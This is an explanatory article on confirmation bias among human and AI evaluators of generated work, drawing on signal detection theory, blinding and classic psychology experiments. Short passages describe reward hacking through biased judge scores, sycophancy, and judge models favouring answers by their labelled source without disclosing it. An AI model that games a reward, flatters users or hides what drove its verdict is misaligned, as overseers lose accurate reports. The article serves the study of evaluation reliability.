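# Confirmation bias in judging AI outputs, and how knowing the request changes the verdict

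## What does it mean to judge generated work, and what is confirmation bias?

AI models now produce programs, pictures and texts faster than people can review them, and a person or a program has to judge whether each one is good enough. The judge usually has the user's request, and often also has information about who or what made the work, or what an earlier reviewer thought of it. This information creates expectations, and confirmation bias is, roughly, the habit of finding what one expects to find.

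Suppose a user asks an image model for "a fox asleep in a hollow log" and gets back an orange oval inside a brown tube. Someone who hasn't read the request may call it a hot dog, while someone who has may call the same picture a fox and even make out the curve of a back.

The second viewer has not necessarily made a mistake. If a user asked for a fox, the oval is very probably an attempt at one, and anyone trying to work out what the picture is meant to show should use that fact. But the user probably wants to know whether people who see the picture without the request will see a fox, and for that purpose "hot dog" is the more useful answer. The first viewer cannot grade the picture either, though, because she doesn't know that it should contain a fox. An evaluator needs the request to know what counts as success, but reading it also creates an expectation about what is in the picture.

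### What an evaluator receives

The artifact is the thing being judged, such as a program, an image, a drawing made by code, or a text. The request is the instruction the artifact has to satisfy (researchers also call it the prompt, the query or the requirement). An evaluator is any person or model that gives the artifact a verdict or a score. An evaluator could receive the fox picture along with several other things.

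| What the evaluator may receive | In the fox example |
|---|---|
| The artifact | The picture of an orange oval in a brown tube |
| The request | "A fox asleep in a hollow log" |
| A reference answer | Another picture of a sleeping fox, known to be good |
| The maker's name | The name of an illustrator, or of an image model |
| The maker's explanation | "The fox has curled up with its tail over its nose" |
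| An earlier verdict | "A reviewer has already passed this one" |

The request and the reference answer set the standard for judging a work, while the maker's name only suggests how good the work is likely to be. The name is a cue, meaning information that accompanies the work and suggests a verdict without being evidence for it. Explanations are harder to classify. An explanation of a drawing may direct the evaluator to a fox's tail that is really there, or it may only make an oval easier to read as a fox. Earlier verdicts are also hard to classify, because a careful reviewer's opinion deserves some weight. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting false or uninformative verdicts, so that any deference to them counts as error.

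Judges commonly receive information that could bias them. In the training procedure of *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), a judging model sees the original request with each candidate picture and scores the picture from 0 to 10 on several points. It is told to use "only clearly visible evidence", which suggests that the developers saw the risk. Judges can also learn of earlier verdicts in less formal ways. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) mention a note from a previous human reviewer, a label from a cheaper first-pass screen, and a scoring guide written with a particular failure in mind. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that the named source of an answer also matters. Judging models favoured answers attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to an ordinary human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. The models hardly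 ever mentioned these labels when they explained their choices.

Scientists have long dealt with unwanted cues by blinding, which means withholding the information from the evaluator so that it cannot affect the verdict. Hiding the maker's name has little downside, but hiding the request is a problem because, as the fox picture shows, the evaluator needs it to judge whether the work does what was asked.

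### Why models do so much of the grading

People used to do most of this work, and their judgment is still the usual standard for checking other methods. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a translation or summary by its overlap with a reference text, are fast and repeatable but work poorly for tasks with no single right answer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a third option, because they can follow written grading instructions at machine speed.

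Two developments have shifted more of the judging to models. One is the spread of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. The record of a single run can be very long, and Brown and colleagues point out that just understanding it often takes specialist knowledge. The other is the growth of image generation. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but the quality of a picture depends on its appeal, its realism and its fit with the request. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this when describing how researchers came to use multimodal models to evaluate images.

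Developers use the verdicts to rank models, to filter training data, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that pushes a model towards outputs that score well. A person who mistakes an orange oval for a fox misjudges one picture, but if a judging model does so reliably and its scores serve as the reward, training will push the image model towards drawing orange ovals when asked for foxes.

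Three kinds of model evaluator come up again and again. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads an artifact and returns a score, a preference or a critique. The survey by You and colleagues writes its basic form as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the artifact, C is everything else the judge receives, and ŷ is the verdict. The notation is spare, but it states the problem well: keep x fixed, change C, and see whether ŷ moves. Some changes to C ought to move it. A picture of a fox should fail if the request was for a badger. A change of the maker's name should leave it where it was.

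An agentic judge can gather evidence of its own before it decides. It may run the program, open the files, or query a database and count the rows. The survey describes this as a loop. At step t the judge has a record s_t of the case so far. It picks a check a_t, gets back a result o_t, and updates the record:

a_t ~ π(· | s_t),  o_t = Ω(a_t),  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),  ŷ = g(s_T)

Here π is the judge's way of choosing checks, Ω returns the result of a check, u is the updating rule, and g turns the final record into a verdict. The starting record s_0 contains the artifact and any context the judge received, so a cue in that context is in the record before the first check, even though we might hope that a judge that can run its own checks will rely less on what others have told it.

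A vision-language model takes images and text as input and is the usual evaluator for pictures. It can serve as a plain LLM judge or, if given tools, as an agentic judge.

### Confirmation bias

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, describes the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". People do this unwittingly, unlike a barrister who deliberately argues one side of a case. They do it to protect beliefs they care about, but in the experiments he reviews, they also test hypotheses one-sidedly when they have no personal stake in them. So a hired grader who doesn't care whether the oval is a fox may still judge it unfairly.

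The bias has three forms. In search, the evaluator looks for evidence that would turn up if the expectation were right. A reviewer who thinks a program works tries it on ordinary inputs, where it probably does work, and never tries an empty file or a negative number. In interpretation, the evaluator sees the same evidence as everyone else but reads it as fitting the expectation, taking a dark smudge for a closed eye. In memory, the evaluator recalls the evidence as more favourable than it was, which could easily happen to someone who reads a long program in the morning and writes the verdict after lunch. Nickerson's one-line definition covers only seeking and interpreting, though his review describes people who misremembered evidence as fitting their theories. Later definitions tend to include all three forms, among them the one that *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses to test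 language models.

Nickerson also gives the logic of the mistake, and it is worth working through because it explains how a careful evaluator can go wrong. How much an observation D says about a hypothesis H depends on a ratio,

p(D | H) / p(D | not H)

that is, the probability of seeing D if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if H is false. If the two are equal the ratio is 1, and the observation says nothing either way. Let H be "a fresh viewer would recognise a fox". Suppose that 95% of recognisable fox pictures are orange, and that 95% of failed ones are orange too, since the model got the colour right and the shape wrong. Then orange is worthless as evidence. Suppose pointed ears appear in 80% of the recognisable pictures and 10% of the failures. Then ears count eight to one in favour. (The figures are invented.)

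An evaluator who knows the request can easily consider how likely an image's features are if it shows what was requested, and forget to consider how likely they are if it shows something else. If the request was for a sleeping fox, the evaluator may note that the image shows something orange, lying down, inside something brown and hollow, without noticing that a hot dog also fits that description. Nickerson reports the view of the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom that much of what is called confirmation bias comes down to this neglect of the alternative.

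Grading instructions can encourage confirmation bias. The judge prompt in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives the model the original request and the picture, then has it work through a checklist covering the number of subjects, whether the main ones are present, and their positions and colours. The prompt also tells the judge to be critical and look for contradictions, which works against the bias. Still, the questions come from the request, and none of them is about what else the picture might be.

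All three forms of confirmation bias could occur in an agentic judge's loop. An expectation could affect which checks the judge picks (search), what it keeps in its record (memory), and how it turns the record into a verdict (interpretation). The correspondence is loose, and nobody has settled whether a language model has beliefs or expectations in Nickerson's sense. The experiments on models do not depend on the answer. Researchers change a cue or the request, keep the artifact the same, and measure the share of verdicts that change, called the flip rate.

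### Neighbouring biases, and loose labels

Several other biases can produce similar verdicts. Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first number one sees, as when an evaluator who has just heard "eight out of ten" gives the fox picture a seven. Framing is reaching different conclusions from logically equivalent descriptions, such as "nine of the ten tests passed" and "one of the ten tests failed". The halo effect is letting one good quality raise the marks for unrelated ones, as when good lighting in the picture raises the mark for the fox itself. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable once one knows it, so a reviewer who has heard about the crash finds the bug obvious. In AI research, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to adapt its output to please the user even when the result is flawed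 or wrong.

The first two trace back to the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) summarises. Researchers on AI evaluation have added their own terms, such as self-preference bias, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

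AI papers separate confirmation bias much less clearly from related effects. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, cite Nickerson for the definition of confirmation bias, but they measure how a model's answers change when a question presupposes its own answer. For instance, a question might ask which health risks of the flavouring MSG science has proven, instead of whether it has proven any. One could equally call that a leading question, and when only the wording changes, it is close to framing. Brown and colleagues apply the term to judges that give way to a note from a supposed expert, and they compare this behaviour to sycophancy.

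Sycophancy is no better defined. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an influential early study that used the term for three things: answers that match the user's views, answers that defer to the user's factual claims, and answers that copy the user's errors. Batzner and colleagues count five ways of measuring sycophancy and mention a paper in which the term became "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 drafts. In one of the five, the experimenter shows a model a picture with a misleading statement about it and checks whether the model agrees, which is very nearly the fox example under a different name.

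So an experiment's label is a poor guide to its findings. It is safer to ask what the researchers changed, what they held fixed, and how they knew the correct verdict, or ground truth. They have to establish the ground truth without the evaluator's help, for example by running tests on a program.

### Measuring the effect

If knowing the request makes an evaluator pass more pictures, the evaluator may have become either better at recognising good ones or more lenient. An evaluator can err by passing an artifact that fails the request (false acceptance) or by failing one that satisfies it (false rejection), and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors.

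Signal detection theory measures how well an evaluator can tell good work from bad separately from how lenient they are. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the arithmetic in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The theory assumes that each artifact gives the evaluator a stronger or weaker impression, in this case of how well it fits the request. Good artifacts leave stronger impressions on average, but impressions vary, so those from good and bad artifacts form overlapping bell curves. The evaluator accepts any artifact whose impression exceeds a certain threshold. The distance between the curves' peaks measures the evaluator's ability to tell good from bad, and the position of the threshold determines how strong an impression must be for them to accept the artifact.

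Let H be the share of good artifacts that the evaluator accepts, and F the share of bad ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

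Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two peaks. When d′ is zero, the evaluator cannot tell good work from bad. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the evaluator leans towards "yes", and the lower c is, the more readily the evaluator accepts work.

For example, an evaluator might accept 90% of good artifacts and 30% of bad ones. A table or spreadsheet gives z(90%) ≈ 1.28 and z(30%) ≈ −0.52. The difference, calculated from the unrounded values, is d′ ≈ 1.81, and half the sum with its sign reversed is c ≈ −0.38. This evaluator tells good from bad fairly well and is somewhat lenient.

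If something lowers c by 0.40, to about −0.78, and d′ stays the same, then z(H) = d′/2 − c is about 1.68 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c is about −0.12. H is then about 95% and F about 45%. If good and bad artifacts are equally common, these rates give the following results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good artifacts accepted (H) | 90% | 95% |
| Bad artifacts accepted (F) | 30% | 45% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |
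| Criterion (c) | −0.38 | −0.78 |
| Measured pass rate | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 80% | 75% |

The work is the same and the verdicts on it have got worse, but anyone who sees only the pass rate will conclude that the work has improved by ten points. Among the artifacts that pass, the share of bad ones has risen from a quarter to nearly a third.

The same shift can also raise accuracy. If nine artifacts in ten are good, accuracy rises from 88% to about 91%, because the evaluator now rejects fewer of the many good ones, but false acceptances still go up by half. Whether a more lenient evaluator is worse depends on how common bad work is and how much harm it does when accepted.

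A shift of 0.40 is realistic. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge the same answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. The explanations lowered c by 0.39 to 0.45 on average but did not clearly change average d′. The judges' accuracy fell by less than two points, while the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

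The distinction also affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, so remedies that assume the inspectors have stopped seeing the faults would fail.

The measure d′ is independent of the evaluator's leniency only if both curves are normal and equally wide. This can't be checked from yes-or-no verdicts alone; it requires graded ratings. In a small test, an evaluator may also accept every good artifact, which makes H 100% and z(H) infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances in each group and 1 to the number of artifacts in each group before calculating the shares.

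## How does an expectation change what a person sees and accepts?

An evaluator who expects an artifact to satisfy its request can wrongly pass it by misreading the artifact or by reinterpreting the request to fit it. Take the orange oval in a brown tube, made for the request "a fox asleep in a hollow log". One viewer makes out the curve of a back and a tucked-in tail, which nobody would find there without having read the request. Another viewer correctly sees a plain orange oval and no fox, but decides that an oval of the right colour will do because the user never asked for detail and probably wanted something minimal.

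A closer look at the picture might change her mind, but it won't change his, because he hasn't misread it. The classic experiments on expectation mostly concern misreading. The evidence on rereading is more scattered, and comes from software testing, hindsight research, hiring experiments and, more recently, observation of people grading language model outputs.

### Misreading the artifact

In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people slides that began out of focus and slowly sharpened. They used eight colour pictures, three degrees of starting blur, and sharpening times of 13, 35 or 122 seconds (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Object Recognition’s Garden Path*). The projector stopped at a point where most people still could not identify the picture, and the viewers then reported what they saw. All the viewers of a picture ended with the same image, but those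 who had started with a blurrier version were less likely to identify it. In a second experiment, people who watched pictures sharpen did far worse than people who watched them blur (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005, *Object identification in preschool children and adults*).

Bruner and Potter's explanation was that people guess early and keep a wrong guess because for some time nothing in the picture plainly contradicts it. Later researchers have doubted this. *The Role of Cognitive Factors in the Recognition of Ambiguous Visual Stimuli*, a 1965 report from the Educational Testing Service, found that people who made many early guesses were more likely to recognise a slide early. One would expect the opposite if wrong guesses hindered recognition. The finding isn't decisive, though, because people who were good at piecing together a scattered picture both guessed more and recognised the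 slides sooner.

Rohrlich and colleagues think the error starts before the guess, when the viewer groups patches of the picture together. In an older study they describe, people looked at a blurred black puppy with a dark shadow beneath it, took the shadow for part of the animal, and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Someone who gives up on "bull" but still counts the shadow as part of the body will only make another wrong guess. Rohrlich and colleagues found in their own experiments that blurring a picture delayed recognition considerably, while breaking it into fragments did not. This fits their account, because blurring keeps the large shapes that people group together and fragmenting removes them. If they are right, an evaluator who tries to doubt the fox may still group the patches in the same way.

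In these experiments, viewers formed the expectation from their own first look. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) supplied one from outside, as a request does. They asked 70 Princeton students to assess the academic ability of a nine-year-old girl, Hannah. Some students saw film of her in a wealthy suburb and read that her parents were graduates. Others saw her in a run-down urban district and read that her parents had only finished high school. Half of each group then watched the same 12-minute film of Hannah taking a test, in which she got some questions right and some wrong at both easy and difficult levels.

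Students who saw only the neighbourhood mostly placed Hannah close to her actual school grade. On a separate list of traits, they ticked "insufficient information" for 43% of the items. Students who also saw the test ticked it for only 22%, and they rated her ability above her grade if they thought she was well off and below it if they thought she was poor. They also disagreed about how many questions she had answered correctly in the film. Those who expected her to do well estimated 94% of the easy questions and 69% of the moderately difficult ones, while those who expected her to do badly estimated 79% and 53%. Their estimates for the hardest questions were almost identical.

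The groups were small, at 15 students each. Hannah's background had little effect on the students' ratings of her ability unless they also saw the film. Darley and Gross conclude that people treated the background as a hypothesis, tested it with a bias towards confirming it, and then believed their judgment came from the film. A reviewer who has studied the picture or run the program may make the same mistake, because he can point to evidence and feel that he has judged on nothing else.

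People also judge the quality of evidence by whether they like its conclusion. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. Participants rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods between groups, so a difference in the quality of the methods cannot explain these ratings.

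Some of that discounting may be reasonable, since a result that contradicts much of what one knows is more likely to contain an error. The experiment's better-known finding, that participants reported more extreme views after reading the mixed evidence, has weaker support. Everyone read both studies, so there was no comparison group, and participants were judging their own change of mind. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that such polarisation occurs but is infrequent. The lopsided ratings matter more than polarisation for evaluators, because their job is to give ratings.

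### Choosing what to check

An evaluator often has to gather the evidence, for instance by choosing which inputs to run a program on. Wason (1960) studied this kind of choice in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

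Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Before that announcement, the six had proposed eight sets on average and the 22 fewer than four. The six also tried about eighteen sets that did not fit their current ideas for every ten that did, while the 22 tried only two or three. When Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted it more than half the time, and a few students announced the same rule again in different words.

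Wason took this as a failure to look for evidence that could prove an idea wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since reported the same tendency in language models. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) object that "positive testing", or testing the cases one expects to fit, is often a good way to discover a mistake. Whether it works depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two".

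| True rule | A test that refutes the guess | Can sets that fit the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (wider than the guess) | 2, 4, 7 fits the rule | No |
| Three even numbers (overlaps the guess) | 1, 3, 5 does not fit, or 4, 6, 2 does | Yes |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower than the guess) | 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes, and only they can |

Wason designed his task to create the situation in the top row, where a student can keep proposing sets that go up by two and never get a "no". A code reviewer is usually in the situation in the bottom row. Her hypothesis is that the program works on every valid input, and if that is wrong, it is too wide, because the program fails on some valid input. She can find that failure only by testing valid inputs, on which she expects the program to work.

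Wason was still right that people often choose tests that their guess and its rivals would both pass, and become confident after very few of them. The set 6, 8, 10 gets a "yes" whether the rule is "increasing by two" or just "increasing", so by Nickerson's ratio the answer doesn't help to choose between them. Klayman and Ha describe a variant by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that supports this. The experimenters sorted every set into one of two named classes, DAX and MED, instead of answering yes or no. People proposed even fewer sets that they expected to break the rule they were testing, yet they solved the puzzle much more often, because they now treated DAX and MED as two rules and tested both. A reviewer likewise needs a rival idea of what the program might be doing, or of what the user might have meant.

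### Rereading the request

Suppose the request is "return the second largest number", and a model writes code that sorts the list in descending order and returns the second item. Two reviewers, Ruth and Tom, first test it on [7, 2, 9]. The code sorts this into 9, 7, 2 and returns 7, and both are satisfied. Then they try [5, 5, 3].

Ruth works out the answer before she runs the code. The largest number is 5 and the next number down is 3, so she writes down 3. The code sorts the list into 5, 5, 3, takes the second item and returns 5. This doesn't match her note, so she reports a fault.

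Tom runs the code first and sees 5. He wonders how 5 can be the second largest number when it is also the largest. Then he notices that the list has two fives, so one can be the largest and the other the second largest. He decides that duplicates must count and passes the code.

| Input | Code returns | Right answer if duplicates count | Right answer if only different values count |
|---|---|---|---|
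| [7, 2, 9] | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| [4, 4] | 4 | 4 | There isn't one |

Ruth and Tom had the same request, code, input and output, and neither misread anything. They reached opposite verdicts because Ruth decided what the request meant before she looked, and Tom decided afterwards. If the code had returned 3, Tom might well have reasoned that the largest number is 5 and the next one down is 3, and accepted that too. He would still have rejected 17, but the test could not have caught the mistake a programmer was likely to make.

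Software testers have long had a rule that would have stopped him. In his 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers says that a test case must include a precise description of the correct output as well as the input, and that the tester must write this description before running the test. Otherwise the tester will probably accept a result that is plausible but wrong, because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see". That phrase describes misreading, such as a careless tester taking a 5 for a 3, but the rule is at least as useful when a careful tester reads the 5 correctly and then finds a reason why 5 was the right answer. Myers presented the rule as good practice and not as an experimental result, so the question remains whether people really do adjust their expectations to fit what they have seen.

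#### Why the change is hard to notice

Research on hindsight suggests that knowing an outcome makes people judge it to have been more likely, and that they are mostly unaware of this effect. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those whose text ended with a British victory gave it about 57%. Other groups read that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the outcome it had read about as more likely than uninformed readers did.

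They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant, which seems especially close to Tom's case. After he has seen 5, the fact that the list contains two fives looks decisive. If he had seen 3, he would probably have been more struck by the oddity of calling the same number both largest and second largest. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. So telling Tom to forget the output and read the request afresh may not help much.

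Having an expectation beforehand may not help a reviewer either, unless he wrote it down. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. A reviewer who vaguely expected 3 could likewise come to believe, sincerely, that he had expected 5.

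These experiments concern historical and political events, so applying them to the meaning of a request is an extrapolation. An experiment with pictures also gives some reason for caution. Bernstein and colleagues told children aged three to five, and adults, what an object was and then gradually degraded its picture until they said they could no longer identify it. The children claimed to recognise objects in more degraded pictures than they could when they did not know the answer in advance. The adults did not overestimate themselves. Adults can evidently set aside what they know in some simple tasks, so some evaluators who know the answer may still be able to judge how things look without it.

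#### Criteria that fit a favourite

Tom had no particular wish to pass the code. People who do have a preference may adjust their standard to get the result they want. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the experimenters varied which strength went with a man's name and which with a woman's. Participants tended to rate a strength as more important for the job when the male applicant had it.

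Participants saw much the same strengths and weaknesses in men and women with identical files, but changed their view of what the job required depending on the applicant's sex. In another of the experiments, participants committed to the hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that the flexible criteria helped to cause the biased choices and were not merely excuses that people made up afterwards.

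The students who watched Hannah's test did something similar. They disagreed about how hard the questions were, as well as how many she got right. Those who expected her to do well put the test at a grade level of 4.8, and those who expected her to do badly put it at 3.9. A student who thought the test was hard could notice every one of Hannah's mistakes and still think her gifted, and one who thought it was easy could notice all her right answers and still think her ability was low.

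In code review, the person who prefers one reading of the requirement is often the author, and Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs. An author who knows that the program sorts the list and takes the second item can easily come to think that this is what "second largest" means. A reviewer who wants to finish for the day also has a reason to prefer the reading under which the code passes.

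#### Criteria drift

People who grade the outputs of language models change their standards as they go, and sometimes they are right to. Shreya Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift in their 2024 paper *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners use a tool they had built to help developers write criteria for a model's outputs and turn them into automatic checks. The practitioners could not settle their criteria before grading, because they added new ones when they saw failures they had not thought of and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to produce.

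Their explanation is that people need criteria to grade outputs, but discover those criteria by grading. If so, nobody can write a complete standard in advance, and people can't fully follow Myers's rule. The rule works best for a function with a small, exact output, such as the 3 that Ruth can write down. She can't list every way a picture of a sleeping fox might go wrong.

The two kinds of change differ in whether the new standard reflects what the grader wanted all along or what the model happens to produce. She may see a fox with five legs, realise she had never thought to require four, and add the requirement, which makes her standard stricter. Or the model may keep drawing foxes with their eyes open until, after the twentieth picture, she decides that "asleep" only meant lying down. In both cases she should go back over her earlier grades, because otherwise she will have judged the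 third picture and the thirtieth by different standards.

The study had only nine participants, and because it was observational, it can show that criteria changed but not whether they improved. Later in 2024, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues followed up with *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in LLM Evaluation*. They compared the criteria these groups produced and examined how criteria changed after people saw outputs. They recommend involving experts early. This doesn't remove drift, but experts are more likely to have seen unexpected errors before, so they have less to learn from the outputs under review.

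#### When rereading is legitimate

Tom could fairly reply that the request is ambiguous. If 5, 5 and 3 are bids in an auction whose winner pays the second-highest bid, the winner pays 5, so the code is right and Ruth's note is wrong. If they are salaries and the user wants the second-highest level of pay, the answer is 3. Ruth may have written down 3 without noticing the other interpretation.

What distinguishes a legitimate rereading from a biased one is whether the evaluator has a reason for it apart from the output. The auction is such a reason. So is a remark elsewhere in the conversation, a convention in the user's field, or an answer from the user. The mere fact that the code returned 5 usually isn't, as Nickerson's ratio shows when applied to the user's meaning:

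p(code returns 5 | user wants duplicates counted) / p(code returns 5 | user wants different values only)

If the model was given only the words of the request, it would have written the same code whatever the user meant. The two probabilities are then equal, the ratio is 1, and the output gives Tom no information about what the user meant. If the model was also given a long conversation about auctions that Tom has not seen, the ratio could be well above 1, and he would have some grounds for deferring to the model. Even then the evidence would be modest, because sorting a list and taking the second item is the obvious way to write the function, and a programmer may do it without thinking about duplicates.

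Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the people who make this request want only different values counted, and 40% want duplicates counted too. Tom passes the code for all of them and is wrong for 60%. Ruth fails it for all of them and is wrong for 40%. She does better only because her reading happens to be the more common one. If the percentages were reversed, her note would lead to more wrong verdicts than his habit of looking first. Writing down an expectation does not make it correct, but it lets Ruth see a discrepancy when the code returns 5, and she can ask the user about it before she gives a verdict. Tom sees no discrepancy, so he has no reason to ask.

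Tom can also check his verdict afterward by asking whether he would have passed the code if it had returned 3. If he would have failed it, he is at least applying a definite reading of the request, and he should hold every other program to the same one. If he would have passed it, he thinks the request permits either answer. That can be a good standard, but he should state it and report that the code satisfies one reading of an ambiguous request, rather than that it is correct.

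The same check works for the viewer who passed the orange oval. Many requests leave the style open, and a user who asks for a fox may be happy with a photograph, a cartoon or four lines of ink. Even a standard this wide excludes pictures in which people cannot recognise a fox. If the user had earlier asked for flat icons in two colours, the viewer would have good reason to accept a very simple fox, but he would still have to decide whether an oval counts as one. If the oval itself is his only evidence that the user wanted something so minimal, he should fail the picture or ask the user.

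## Why do scientists hide information from the people who measure?

Fischhoff's readers could not ignore an outcome they knew, even when he asked them to. Warnings and good intentions do little to counter an expectation, so scientists usually try to keep the observer from forming one.

### A horse and sixty rats

The best-known early case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans succeeded only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners moved their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing it, so telling them not to would have achieved little. Pfungst found the cause by using questioners who did not know the answer.

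Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode tested the same idea on experimenters in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963). They gave 12 psychology students five ordinary laboratory rats each. They arbitrarily labeled half the students' rats "bright" and the other half's "dull", telling the students that the rats had been bred to be good or bad at mazes. The students ran each rat through a simple maze ten times a day for five days. The "bright" rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day and the "dull" rats about 1.5. The "dull" rats also refused to leave the start on 29% of runs, compared with 11% for the "bright" ones.

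The label may have changed the rats themselves. Students with "bright" rats said they liked them more and handled them more gently, and a calm rat may well learn faster. Or the students may have counted doubtful runs generously, which would have changed only the records. In *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect* (1968), Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver argued that misrecording and even invention could explain many such results. They reviewed 31 experiments and thought that most did not clearly show an effect. Ten years later Rosenthal and Donald Rubin counted 345 studies of interpersonal expectations, and roughly a third had statistically significant results in the predicted direction. That is far more than chance would produce, but it doesn't show how the effect came about in the maze. The maze experiment was also smaller than its 60 rats suggest, because it had only 12 students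 with expectations.

When someone grades finished work, such as a picture of a fox, their expectations can affect the grade they record but not the work itself. To measure that effect alone, two people have to assess the same thing, one with the information that creates the expectation and one without it. Medical researchers have sometimes done this.

### Two assessors for the same patients

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or the usual care. An assessor then judges how the patients are doing. The assessor is blinded if they don't know which treatment each patient had. A few trials have used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome, and Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a Danish researcher on trial methods, led three reviews of them.

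The design is strong because the two assessors judge the same patients, so differences in the illness, the drug or the quality of care cannot explain why one of them sees a larger benefit. All of these can differ between a blinded trial and a separate unblinded one.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, looked at yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds of failure in the comparison group. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. An odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment. Here is an invented trial with 100 patients in each group.

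| | Unhealed, treated group | Unhealed, comparison group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded assessor | 40 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded assessor | 30 | 50 | 0.43 |

Dividing the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.64. A value of 1 would mean that knowing the treatment made no difference, and a lower value means that the unblinded assessor saw a larger benefit. The example matches the average the reviewers found across 21 trials with 4,391 patients, which had a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average, with a confidence interval of 4% to 57%.

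The unblinded assessors were more optimistic than their blinded colleagues about all patients, especially those who had the new treatment. They recorded 18% fewer failures in the comparison groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. In signal detection theory, this looks like a lower criterion for all patients and a still lower one for treated patients. Nobody can calculate d′ from these trials because the blinded verdicts, though better protected from bias, are not ground truth.

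Very few errors were also enough to cause the bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Across the trials, changing the verdicts on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. In the invented trial, the assessors disagree about 10 patients in 200, but all ten disagreements favour the treatment. High agreement between two graders is therefore poor evidence that neither is biased, and it helps to check which side their disagreements favour.

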